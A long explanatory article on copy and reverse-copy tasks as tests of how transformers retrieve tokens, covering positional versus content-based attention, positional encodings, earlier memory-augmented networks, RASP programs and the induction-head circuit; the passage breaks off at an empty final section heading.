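# Copy and reverse-copy tasks as tests of how transformers retrieve tokens

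## Copying, attention and two ways to find a token

A copy task requires a language model to repeat a sequence of tokens, and a reverse-copy task requires it to write the sequence backwards. Tokens are the whole words, pieces of words or single characters that a language model reads and writes. Researchers use these tasks to study how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind essentially all large language models, retrieves a particular token from text it has already read. The tasks are useful for this because the experimenter knows where in the input each token of the correct answer appears.

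In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) write the input as an opening marker, $N$ tokens called the source, and a separator, after which the model has to produce $N$ more tokens. In unique-token copy, no token occurs twice in the source, while in repeated-token copy tokens may recur. Their test strings consist of letters and digits separated by spaces, so that the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) makes each character a separate token. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) began the input with a written instruction, "Copy the following words" or "Reverse the following words", followed by the list.

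Take the source K T B R. With the opening marker left out of the numbering, a correct forward copy and a correct reverse copy look like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward copy | K | T | B | R | sep. | K | T | B | R |
| Reverse copy | K | T | B | R | sep. | R | B | T | K |

In forward copy, the model has to produce the letter B from position 7, where it has just written T. In reverse copy, it has to produce B from position 6, where it has just written R. In both cases the answer position, the place in the source that holds the correct next token, is position 3. The matching position is the place in the source that holds the token the model has just written. This is position 2 (T) in forward copy and position 4 (R) in reverse copy. The offset is the distance between the position from which the model is predicting and the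 position it reads, so for B in forward copy it is 7 − 3 = 4.

### From tokens to a prediction

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the transformer for translation, with one half (the encoder) to read a sentence and another half (the decoder) to write one. Most later language models keep only the decoder, hence "decoder-only". In the formal account that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give, such a model begins by turning each token $w_i$ into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In the simplest version this vector is a sum of two parts, one for the token and one for its position:

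$$x_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$$

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, a small network that processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It is the model's working state at one position. It starts out as little more than "T", and later layers can add other information, such as that K came just before. Whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

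The model computes the next token from the state at the last position, appends that token to the input, and runs again. After K T B R and the separator, it should produce K, then T, and so on until the copy is complete. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

A decoder also has a causal mask, which blocks every position from reading positions to its right. When the model computes the state at position 2, where the source has T, it cannot read the B at position 3, so that state cannot record that B comes next. Position 3 can store both its own letter and the fact that T came before it. A model that has just written T and must write B next therefore cannot get B from position 2, the position that matches T.

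### What one attention head computes

The attention step consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the state at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query stands for what position $i$ needs, the key for what a position offers as a label, the value for what it hands over. The head compares the query at $i$ with the key at each visible position $j$, and turns the resulting scores into weights:

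$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

The formula for the weights is the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. The limit $m \le i$ in the sum is the causal mask, which programmers implement by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity. The head then computes the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the state at position $i$.

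Suppose the model is at position 7 of the forward copy, and a head there gives the seven visible positions the scores 0, 1, 6, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The exponential of 6 is about 403, that of 1 is about 2.7, and that of 0 is 1. The exponentials sum to about 413, so position 3 gets 403/413, or 97.7 percent, of the weight, and the head's output is very close to the value of B. With a score of 3 instead of 6, position 3 would get only 68 percent. If the input had a thousand more visible positions, each with a score of 0, even a score of 6 would give position 3 only 29 percent, because softmax gives every visible position some weight and these small weights add up. A head that picks out one token cleanly in a short input can therefore mix in many others in a long one, even though its parameters are the same.

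Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a head does two separable jobs. The query and key matrices determine where it reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it brings back and in what form. In their notation, only the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ matter, and a researcher can analyse each separately. In a copy task, a head that attends to the source R therefore need not return "R". If an earlier layer has added to the state at position 4 the information that B came before, the value matrix can pick out that information and drop the rest. An attention map therefore shows only which positions read from which.

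### By content or by position

A transformer can find a token in two ways. Content-based retrieval locates a position by what is stored there, and positional retrieval locates it by its index or its distance from the current position, whatever token it holds.

In the forward copy, content-based retrieval of B starts from the T at position 7. The head forms a query for a token preceded by T, which matches only position 3. This requires a head in an earlier layer to have already written into each position which token came just before it. Elhage and colleagues described this pair of heads as the induction circuit. In reverse copy, the model starts from R. It can search for the source's R at position 4 and retrieve the preceding token recorded there, which is B.

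Positional retrieval finds a token by its position, regardless of the letters. At position 7 in the forward copy, the model can find B using either "read position 3" or "read four places back". The second rule works for this whole copy because K, T, B and R are each four places behind the position from which the model predicts them. No fixed distance works for reverse copy because the distance grows with every token written. For example, B is three places back, and the T after it is five places back.

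*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast as two algorithms. The position-based algorithm derives some representation of the index $k$ and uses it to fetch the $k$-th source token. The context-based algorithm finds a stretch of the input similar to the last few output tokens and copies the token next to it. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction by how a single head behaves when the input tokens are shuffled. The head is positional if its attention stays on the same positions, and symbolic, the paper's term for content-based, if its attention moves with the tokens.

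Content-based and positional retrieval are less cleanly separated in a whole model than in a single head. The forward content-based route requires labeling each position with its predecessor, so some head has to use position to read exactly one place back.

### Four ways to supply the order of tokens

Queries and keys computed from tokens alone contain no information about the tokens' order. A positional encoding gives the transformer this information, and the choice of encoding affects which of these retrieval rules a head can express easily.

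**Learned absolute positions.** The model learns one vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer, as GPT-3 did. A head can then read position 3 directly by matching a query to the vector for that position. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) notes that such a model has no vector for positions beyond its training length.

A model with no positional encoding (NoPE) gets only the tokens and the causal mask, but the mask reveals their order because a head that spreads its attention evenly at position $i$ gives the opening marker less weight as $i$ grows. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer can recover absolute positions this way, and that later layers can then score tokens by relative distance. So a head can match content from the first layer, and can use position after an earlier layer has recovered it.

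**Rotary encoding (RoPE).** The model rotates each query and key through angles proportional to their positions before comparing them. The score then depends on the two tokens' contents and on a rotation set by the distance between them, written $R_{i-j}$ in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025). A head can therefore attend to the token four positions back, to a token with matching content, or use a mix of position and content.

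ALiBi subtracts a distance penalty $m(i-j)$ from each attention score. Press and colleagues fixed the slope $m$ for each head before training. In their models with eight heads, the slopes range from 1/2 to 1/256, so the penalty for a key four places back is 2 in one head and less than 0.02 in another. A head can favor the most recent good match, but it can't single out the fourth place back by distance alone because nearer positions always have smaller penalties.

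Wen and colleagues report that most leading language models now use RoPE. Urrutia and colleagues build a purely positional RoPE head by making all keys the same vector, which removes content from the comparison, and setting the query so that the rotation aligns it with that vector only at the wanted distance. If each step of position corresponds to a turn of one radian, the wanted distance is 4, and a perfect alignment scores 10, then the score at distance $D$ is $10\cos(D-4)$. From position 7, position 3 scores 10, its two neighbours score 5.4 each, and every other position scores below zero. After the softmax, position 3 holds 98 percent of the weight, so the head returns the letter there, B, and would do the same for any other letter in that position.

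The required distance can also depend on the current token. *CRoPE* (2026) describes a toy task in which one word requires attention one place away and another requires attention two places away. It argues that a single attention layer can do this with RoPE but not with absolute encodings, because adding the token and position vectors at the input fixes their relative weight. Urrutia and colleagues prove that one layer with RoPE can also read a number at the current position and retrieve the item that many places back, for inputs up to any maximum length chosen in advance.

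Copying is harder because no token gives the distance, which depends on the length of the source and so changes from one input to the next. Adding an M to the source, making it K T B R M, causes the "four back" head to fail. From the T in the output it now attends to R, but B is five places back. Wen and colleagues formalized this problem by proving that no one-layer transformer whose encoding registers only relative distance can copy every string of zeros and ones of up to five symbols. They include RoPE, NoPE and ALiBi in this class. Two layers with RoPE are enough, up to a length that depends on how large the model's parameters may be. The lower layer can compute positional features, and the upper layer can use them to match each output position with its place in the source. Ordinary transformers can therefore copy by position, but this does not show that training leads them to do so.

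### Telling the two apart

A correct copy of K T B R does not show which kind of retrieval the model used, because both kinds produce the same four letters. The attention map may not show it either in forward copy, where a head that attends four positions back and a head that searches for the token preceded by T both put their weight on position 3.

An experimenter can tell the two methods apart by changing the input. If the source is rearranged to T B K R and the output so far is still K T, a head that reads four back from position 7 now finds K, while a head that looks for the token preceded by T still finds B, now at position 2. Repeated tokens also distinguish the methods. In the source K T B T R, both B and R are preceded by T, so a head that searches on that one token cannot choose between them, but a head that counts positions can. Longer sources are harder for the counting head, because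 they require distances that the model may never have seen in training. Knowing which method a model uses therefore helps predict which inputs it will fail on, even if it copies well now.

A model may also use both methods. Wen and colleagues trained a small RoPE model, with two heads in its first layer and one in its second, to copy strings of zeros and ones up to 100 symbols long. In the first layer, some attention stayed on the markers around the source, which would help a model count positions. Other attention stayed a constant distance behind each token, which they took as a sign of matching local context. They concluded that the model mixes the two methods. The evidence is suggestive, but a positional head would also attend at a constant distance, and an attention map does not show whether the output depends on what a head attends to. To determine which method a model relies on, researchers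 need inputs for which the two methods would retrieve different tokens, or a way to disrupt one method inside the model and measure the effect on the copy.

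## Early copy and reversal tests and the positional solution

Before transformers existed, researchers gave copy tasks to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and store what they have read in an internal state of fixed size. Long sequences are hard to store in that state, so several groups added a separate memory to the network. They then had to decide how the network would find items in that memory.

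### Two kinds of address

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a neural network, the controller, to a memory of 128 locations. To read, the system gives every location $i$ a weight and takes the weighted sum of the contents $M(i)$. Graves and colleagues built two mechanisms for setting the weights. In the first, content-based addressing, the controller produces a key vector $k$ and the system compares it with every location:

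$$w^c(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, K[k, M(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, K[k, M(j)])}$$

Here $K$ is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\beta$ controls how much of the weight goes to the best match. Transformer attention later used nearly the same formula.

The second mechanism, location-based addressing, starts from the weights of the previous step, $w_{t-1}$. A gate $g$ between 0 and 1 blends old and new:

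$$w^g = g\, w^c + (1-g)\, w_{t-1}$$

The system then shifts the blended weights along the memory, for example by one place, and sharpens them, because repeated shifts would otherwise spread them over several locations. With a shift of one, the network steps through memory in order when $g = 0$, whatever the locations hold, and finds a match and reads the location next to it when $g = 1$.

For the copy task, Graves and colleagues trained the system on sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors, followed by an end marker. Only 256 such vectors exist, so about half of the sequences of length 20 contain a repeat. The network received no input while it wrote its copy, so it could not use its own output as a language model does. It could copy sequences much longer than 20 vectors, with few mistakes at length 50. In a test sequence of length 120, it wrote one vector twice, which shifted everything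 after it one place later. A pointer that failed to advance once would produce this error. A standard LSTM (long short-term memory network, a common recurrent design) without the extra memory failed soon after length 20.

Graves and colleagues also recorded which memory locations the network used. It wrote each vector to one location and moved to the next. At the end marker, it jumped back to the start and read the same locations in the same order. They concluded that the network used content to jump back and location to take each step. In a second task, the network saw a list of items, then one of those items again, and had to return the item that followed it in the list. It searched by content and then shifted by one, the combination that forward content-based copying also needs.

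Graves and colleagues noted that content-based addressing is strictly more general than location-based addressing, since a location's content can include its position. A transformer with learned position vectors relies on this. Graves and colleagues still found a built-in location mechanism essential for some kinds of generalization.

### Stacks, queues and the order of difficulty

Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, gave an LSTM a more restricted memory, such as a stack or a queue. A stack returns the most recently stored item first, and a queue returns the oldest first. If a network stores K, T, B and R in that order, a stack returns R, B, T, K, which is the reverse copy, and a queue returns K, T, B, R. To copy forward from a stack, the network would first have to reach K at the bottom.

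Ordinary stacks and queues add or remove whole items, and gradient-based training cannot adjust all-or-nothing steps. Grefenstette and colleagues therefore let the network add and remove items by degrees between 0 and 1. If the top item has strength 0.3 and the one below it 0.9, a read returns 0.3 of the top item and 0.7 of the one below. They trained networks on sequences of 8 to 64 symbols, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128 with repeats allowed, and tested them on lengths 65 to 128. The table gives the share of test sequences that each network reproduced without error.

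| Memory | Forward copy | Reverse copy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone (best of four depths) | 1% | 4% |
| LSTM with stack | 0% | 100% |
| LSTM with queue | 100% | 0% |
| LSTM with double-ended queue | 100% | 100% |

A double-ended queue allows adding and removing at both ends, and the LSTM learned to use it as a queue for copying and as a stack for reversal. Networks whose memory didn't suit the task did better at the training lengths than on longer sequences. At the training lengths, the stack network copied 89 percent of sequences forward, and the queue network reversed 44 percent. The LSTM's own state could presumably compensate for the wrong memory on shorter sequences, but not on longer ones.

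In formal language theory, which classifies sets of strings by the kind of machine needed to recognize them, reversal is easier than copying, as it is for a stack. *Decision Problems on Copying and Shuffling* (2023) gives the standard results. The strings $ww^R$, where $w^R$ is the reverse of $w$, form a context-free language, meaning that a machine with finitely many internal states and one stack can recognize them. The machine has to switch from storing to removing only once. The strings $ww$ do not form a context-free language if the alphabet has at least two letters. In KTBR RBTK, the matching letters nest like brackets, with the two Ks outermost and the two Rs innermost. In KTBR KTBR, the matches cross, and a single stack cannot keep track of crossing matches.

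*Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) explains that, without a separator, a machine reading $ww^R$ from left to right also has to guess where the first half ends. The separator in a copy task marks that point. *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (2023) applied the ranking to transformers by testing them on $ww$, with $ww^R$ as the simpler counterpart.

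There is no strong reason to expect transformers to find reversal easier than copying, as a machine with a single stack does. A stack exposes only its top token, but an attention head scores every visible position at once, so it can read any token directly without removing others. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) cites theoretical and experimental work in which transformers copied better than modern recurrent networks, because a recurrent network has to compress the source into its fixed-size state. A transformer instead has to compute where to look. If it does this by position, reversal may be harder than copying, because the distance to the correct source token changes at every step.

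### Reversal as a short program

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, wrote out the positional solution to reversal explicitly. They designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. `select` compares keys with queries and marks which positions each position should read, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. Together they make up an attention head. Arithmetic at a single position corresponds to the feed-forward step. With the computation of the length written out, reversal takes four lines:

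```
length    = 1 / aggregate(select_all, indicator(indices == 0))
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip      = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

RASP numbers positions from 0. On the source K T B R, the program computes these values:

| Quantity | K | T | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 at the first position, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
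| Average over all positions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Length (1 divided by the average) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mirrored index | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Token read there | R | B | T | K |

The first line computes the length with attention. Each position attends equally to all positions, exactly one of which holds a 1, so the average is one over the length. The second line subtracts each index from the length to get the mirrored index. In the third line, each position selects the position at its mirrored index, and the fourth line fetches the token stored there. The program selects positions without using the letters, so it works equally well on a source of four identical letters.

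The program describes an encoder, which attends to the whole input and writes all its outputs at once, in place. A decoder cannot do this because the causal mask stops the first position from reading the last. (*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduces RASP-L, a later variant of the language that applies this mask by default.) A decoder can use the same idea if it writes the reversed sequence after the separator. With $n$ source tokens numbered from 1, the prediction made at position $p$ should copy the token at position $2n + 1 - p$. For K T B R, the prediction made at position 6 should copy B from position 3.

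Weiss and colleagues used such programs to predict how large a transformer a task requires. Each `aggregate` becomes a head, and a head must be in a later layer than anything it depends on. Since `flip` needs the length, and computing the length takes one head, they predicted that two layers with one head each would be enough for reversal.

They trained four transformers of this size on sequences of up to 100 tokens, drawn at random from an alphabet of 100, and the best reached 99.99 percent accuracy. With one layer instead of two, average accuracy fell from 99.9 to 23.1 percent. To check whether the missing layer caused the drop, they also trained one-layer models with two heads and vectors twice as large, and these reached only 41.2 percent. This supports the prediction that reversal needs a second layer, although failed training runs cannot prove that no one-layer solution exists.

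Attention maps from a trained model partly matched the program. The second-layer head read the mirrored position, as `flip` does. The first-layer head favored the last position instead of spreading its attention evenly. This could be another way to get the length, since the last index is always one less, but Weiss and colleagues did not test this. They compared the patterns by eye and tested only lengths that the models had seen in training. The results therefore do not show whether the trained models would reverse longer sequences, which the program does without any change.

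### Keeping track of a place

In *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) tested longer sequences, though with recurrent networks. An encoder network read a string of digits, and a decoder network wrote the output while attending to the encoder's states. They trained on 10,000 strings of 5 to 10 digits and tested on lengths 15, 30 and 100. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right, and the scores below are medians of five runs.

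Attention by content alone scored 0 percent in both directions at all three lengths. A string of 15 digits has to contain repeats, so a search for a particular digit can match several places. Relative attention, which adds a term for the distance between the decoder's step and the source position, scored 100 percent on forward copy at every length and 0 percent on reverse copy.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea attributed the difference between forward and reverse copy to changes in the distance between the decoder step and the source position it reads. Their decoder counts its own steps from 1, so in forward copy step $t$ always reads position $t$, and the distance is zero for a source of any length. In reverse copy of four digits, the distances are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and a longer source introduces new distances. The forward result does not apply to decoder-only transformers, where the forward distance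 depends on source length.

A learned gate solved reverse copy by changing the order of the memory. It blends the encoder's states in their original order with the same states in reverse order. When the gate selects the reversed states, the decoder only has to copy forward. This raised relative attention to 100 percent in both directions, even at length 100. The designers had programmed the reversal in, so the network only had to learn which direction to use.

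A harder test required the network to repeat each digit once, three times or five times, depending on its value. The step number then no longer determines the position in the source, and relative attention with the gate fell to 0 percent at length 30. OneStep attention also uses the gate, but it starts from the last position it attended to and moves forward by at most one. It scored 100 percent at all lengths on this task and on plain copying in both directions. An earlier design, location attention, could in principle have reversed a sequence by starting at the end and stepping backwards, but it reversed fewer than 1 percent of strings at length 15.

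Like the Neural Turing Machine, OneStep attention computes its weights from those of the previous step, which a standard transformer head does not receive. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea left transformers to future work, partly because a transformer attends to the source in several layers at each step and it is unclear which of them should track the position in the source.

### A pointer written by hand

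A transformer can also retrieve by position without training. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent write the weights of small transformers directly in code. One task was to reverse the order of three three-letter words, turning `cat_dog_pig=` into `pig_dog_cat`. The letters inside each word keep their order, whereas reverse copy would give `gip_god_tac`. Veitsman and colleagues also distinguish reversing tokens from reversing words, and point out that the two are the same when every word is a single token.

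The model has one layer, one head and no feed-forward step. Each key $k$ is simply the position's number, counted from 1. If $i$ is the number of characters written so far, the query and the score are

$$q = 9 + i - 8\left\lfloor \frac{i}{4} \right\rfloor, \qquad \text{score} = -(q-k)^2$$

where $\lfloor i/4 \rfloor$ means $i$ divided by 4 and rounded down. The head reads only the position with the highest score, so no weight leaks to other positions as it would with softmax. For the first four characters, $q$ is 9, 10, 11 and 12, which hold `p`, `i`, `g` and the equals sign. The model treats the equals sign as an underscore, and so gets its first separator. The next four queries are 5 to 8, for `dog_`, and the last three are 1 to 3, for `cat`. The offset stays at 3 throughout the first word, then jumps to 11 and to 19. Within a word the head therefore copies forward at a fixed distance,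 and only the jumps between words reverse anything.

The query and key don't depend on the letters, so replacing every letter in the input would leave the attention unchanged, and the two `g`s in the example cause no confusion. The strongest agent that Mehta and colleagues used produced models that were correct on all 2,000 unseen examples in both runs on this task. Because the agent wrote the weights, these results show that one head can do the task by position, but they leave open what training would produce.

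One layer is enough here because the length never changes. The RASP program uses its first layer to find the length, while the hand-built model has it fixed in the constants 9, 8 and 4. With four-letter words, the equals sign would be at position 15, and the head would first read position 12, the second letter of the last word, instead of position 11, the first letter.

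## The induction circuit, 2021 to 2022

The RASP program and the hand-built word reverser both calculate the position of the token they need. This helps little with ordinary text, where a name may recur after any number of words, but searching by content does help. Elhage and colleagues found a circuit that searches this way, the induction circuit, when they analyzed a small trained transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. A circuit is a group of parts inside a network that together do an identifiable job. The induction circuit has a previous-token head in the first layer, which labels each position with the token before it, and an induction head in the second, which searches those labels.

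### The circuit on K T B R

Suppose the model is copying K T B R and has already written K and T, so it predicts the next token from position 7. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 3, which holds B, the head adds information to the state that the preceding token was T.

In the second layer, the induction head at position 7 turns the current token, T, into a query for "preceded by T" and compares it with the notes:

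| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | K | T | B | R | sep. | K | T |
| Note (token before) | start | K | T | B | R | sep. | K |
| Matches the query | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The head compares its query with the notes, not with the tokens themselves, so the T at position 2 does not attract its attention, nearly all of which goes to position 3. The head then copies B by raising B's logit, the score the model gives a candidate next token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Once the model has written B, the same search at position 8 finds R.

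The model needs another rule to produce the first token of the copy. At position 5 the current token is the separator, which has not occurred before, so the induction head has no match. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads without a match attend to the start of the text and add almost nothing.

The note travels through the keys. Write $e_T$ and $e_B$ for the vectors of the two tokens, and $n_T$ for the note that the previous-token head makes out of T. Leaving out positional terms and the scaling factor, the induction head's score for position 3 is

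$$s_{7,3} = (W_Q e_T)\cdot W_K(e_B + n_T) = (W_Q e_T)\cdot(W_K e_B) + (W_Q e_T)\cdot(W_K n_T)$$

The first product compares T with B, and the second compares T with the note about T. Training has to make the second product large whenever the two tokens match, whatever they are. Elhage and colleagues named this arrangement K-composition, because the key matrix of one head reads what an earlier head wrote. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that B has little effect on where the head attends, but B alone determines what the head retrieves.

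Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the weights. They multiplied the matrices along each route and found that the induction heads strongly tended to match a token with itself and to raise the logit of the token they read. The trained circuit was more complicated than the minimal one, however. They later corrected one of their diagrams to show that two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that reads the last several tokens.

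Space is also limited, because the state at position 3 has to hold two tokens at once and a single head can carry only a small vector. In one two-layer model whose states have 256 numbers and whose heads carry 32, an earlier "A B" raises the probability of B after A for almost every pair of tokens, but far more for some pairs than for others. It also raises the probability of tokens with vectors similar to B's. This looks like lossy compression, though its exact form is unclear.

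### Why one layer is not enough

A head computes its score from the states at two positions, the one it predicts from and the one it might read. In the first layer, the state at position 3 contains only B and possibly its position. A query can't match on "preceded by T" there, because no head has added that information yet.

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head could blend the key at a position with the key of the position before:

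$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

$\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. When it is close to 0, position 3 carries the key of T without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, an improvement that ordinary one-layer models never showed. Deeper models with the change improved earlier in training than those without it.

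Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit for the unmodified architecture. Their task is to return, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a one-layer transformer has $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision. If it solves the task for all inputs of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols, then

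$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

The proof uses inputs such as 0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **0** ?, where the bold symbols are arbitrary bits. One of the other positions holds a question mark, and at the final question mark the model must output the bit that came right after the earlier one, here 1. A first-layer head scores each position separately, so the bits make the same contribution to its weighted sum wherever the earlier question mark is. For each head, one average vector and one total summarize that contribution. Because the earlier question mark could come before any of the bits, these summaries together must preserve all of them, which is possible only if the model grows with the number of bits.

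A two-layer transformer avoids the one-layer limit. If the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols, it can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector size, and precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which gives explicit constructions of transformers, cites the one-layer limit as the reason its induction heads need several layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough for heads that match the last $k$ tokens instead of one, for any $k$, where earlier constructions had used three.

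The theorem is less relevant to copy tasks than its title may suggest. Its inputs repeat symbols constantly, so it does not cover unique-token copy. Its task is also hard partly because the match can be anywhere in the input, whereas in a copy task the answer's position follows from the length of the source, and a one-layer model might calculate it. The bound also does not explain why trained one-layer models fail. The models Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ would be about 147,000, while the proof requires at most about 4,100 at that length. These models were large enough to satisfy the bound but still formed no induction heads. A more direct explanation is that their keys contain no information about the preceding token. The theorem does show that widening a single layer cannot replace the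 second layer for inputs of every length.

### The positional half of the circuit

The previous-token head attends by position, and the induction head matches by content. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) separates these jobs in a two-layer construction with one head per layer, where the first layer does not need to compare tokens and the second does not need positional encoding.

Heads in trained models have less clearly separated roles. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads and a learned vector for each absolute position. Evidence suggests that its previous-token heads do not use these vectors to look up the preceding position, though in principle they could. When the position vectors are averaged in blocks of ten, so that ten neighboring positions share the same vector, the model's predictions and the attention of its main previous-token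 heads barely change.

The causal mask seems to supply the fine-grained order instead. Some heads in the earliest layers attend roughly evenly to all preceding tokens, so their output changes steadily along the text. The early previous-token heads use this change to score later positions above earlier ones. Because the mask removes every position after the current one, the current position would score highest, but these heads also lower the score of any token that matches the current token. The position just before it then has the highest score.

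This method is approximate. Head L3H3 (layer 3, head 3, counting from 0) gives the previous token about twice as much attention as everything else combined. For L4H11, which appears to pool the output of several rougher heads, the ratio is about a hundred to one. Scoring down matching tokens also causes an error when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the head then scores down the token it should read. This can happen only if the source repeats tokens. So even the positional half of the circuit in GPT-2 small uses some content.

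Later heads use this stored information about preceding tokens. In one prompt that repeats a list of words, the model completes the list with "turtle" with 99 percent probability. Redirecting L4H11 so that it stores the wrong predecessor at "pirate", and doubling its output, changes the prediction to "pirate" with 65 percent probability. Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes, perhaps because the less precise heads still supply the correct predecessor. A few prompts are weak evidence of how often this happens.

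Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different induction circuit in GPT-2, which they describe as pointer arithmetic. In K T B R, a head at position 7 would first find the earlier T and retrieve its position, 2. The induction head would then add one and read position 3. This circuit carries the information through the query instead of the keys, and it matches the token before moving forward one position. An attention map of the final head would look the same for both circuits.

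### The test on repeated random tokens

Weights are much harder to analyze in large models with feed-forward layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the attended token's logit (copying).

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures prefix matching on a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, that is repeated four times after a start token. The score is the average attention that a head gives from each token to the tokens that followed the same token in earlier repeats. One line of the appendix describes attention to the token *before* the match, which would be a backward-reading head, but the paper's definition and examples all use the token after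 it.

For the copying score, they took another 25 random tokens and computed how much the head raises each token's logit. They divided the increase for the attended token by the total increase for all tokens in the sample and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. They averaged both scores over ten examples.

Random tokens prevent a model from relying on memorized phrases. A model trained on many copies of "Harry Potter" can predict "Potter" after "Harry" without using any earlier tokens. After a random token, the training text makes no continuation much more likely than the others, and these models had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a guess would rarely be right. A model that predicts the second repeat correctly therefore has to take the answer from the first.

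The test does not rule out positional retrieval. Each token's previous copy lies exactly 25 places back, so the token to read is always 24 places back, and a head that read from that distance regardless of content would also score well. Olsson and colleagues have separate evidence from their small attention-only models, in which the prefix-matching score correlated well with a weight-based measure of how strongly a head matches the current token against the output of previous-token heads. They did not have the same check for large models.

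A head with a high score may also do more than copy. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head scored 0.85 for prefix matching and 0.20 for copying. On a passage in English, French and German, it attended to the words that had to come next in the translation.

### What happens during training

Olsson and colleagues studied whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting late tokens in a text better than early ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 40 layers.

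In every model with more than one layer, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training curve showed a bump. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show this abrupt improvement.

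The errors also changed. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", so searching for what came after "Mrs" last time would produce this error.

Timing alone cannot show that the heads cause the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from the small models. Almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models turned out to depend on induction heads. They did not run these removals on the large models, because the cost rises faster than model size. Their own summary of the evidence reflects this:

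| Claim about in-context learning | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward steps | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) describes an alternative explanation as especially plausible for large models. Other circuits that combine heads from different layers may form in the same window of training as induction heads, and they could account for much of the improvement in in-context learning. This uncertainty matters less for copying than for in-context learning in general, because induction heads copy repeated sequences by definition. However, it is still unclear how much of a large model's copying depends on them.

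### What later ablations added

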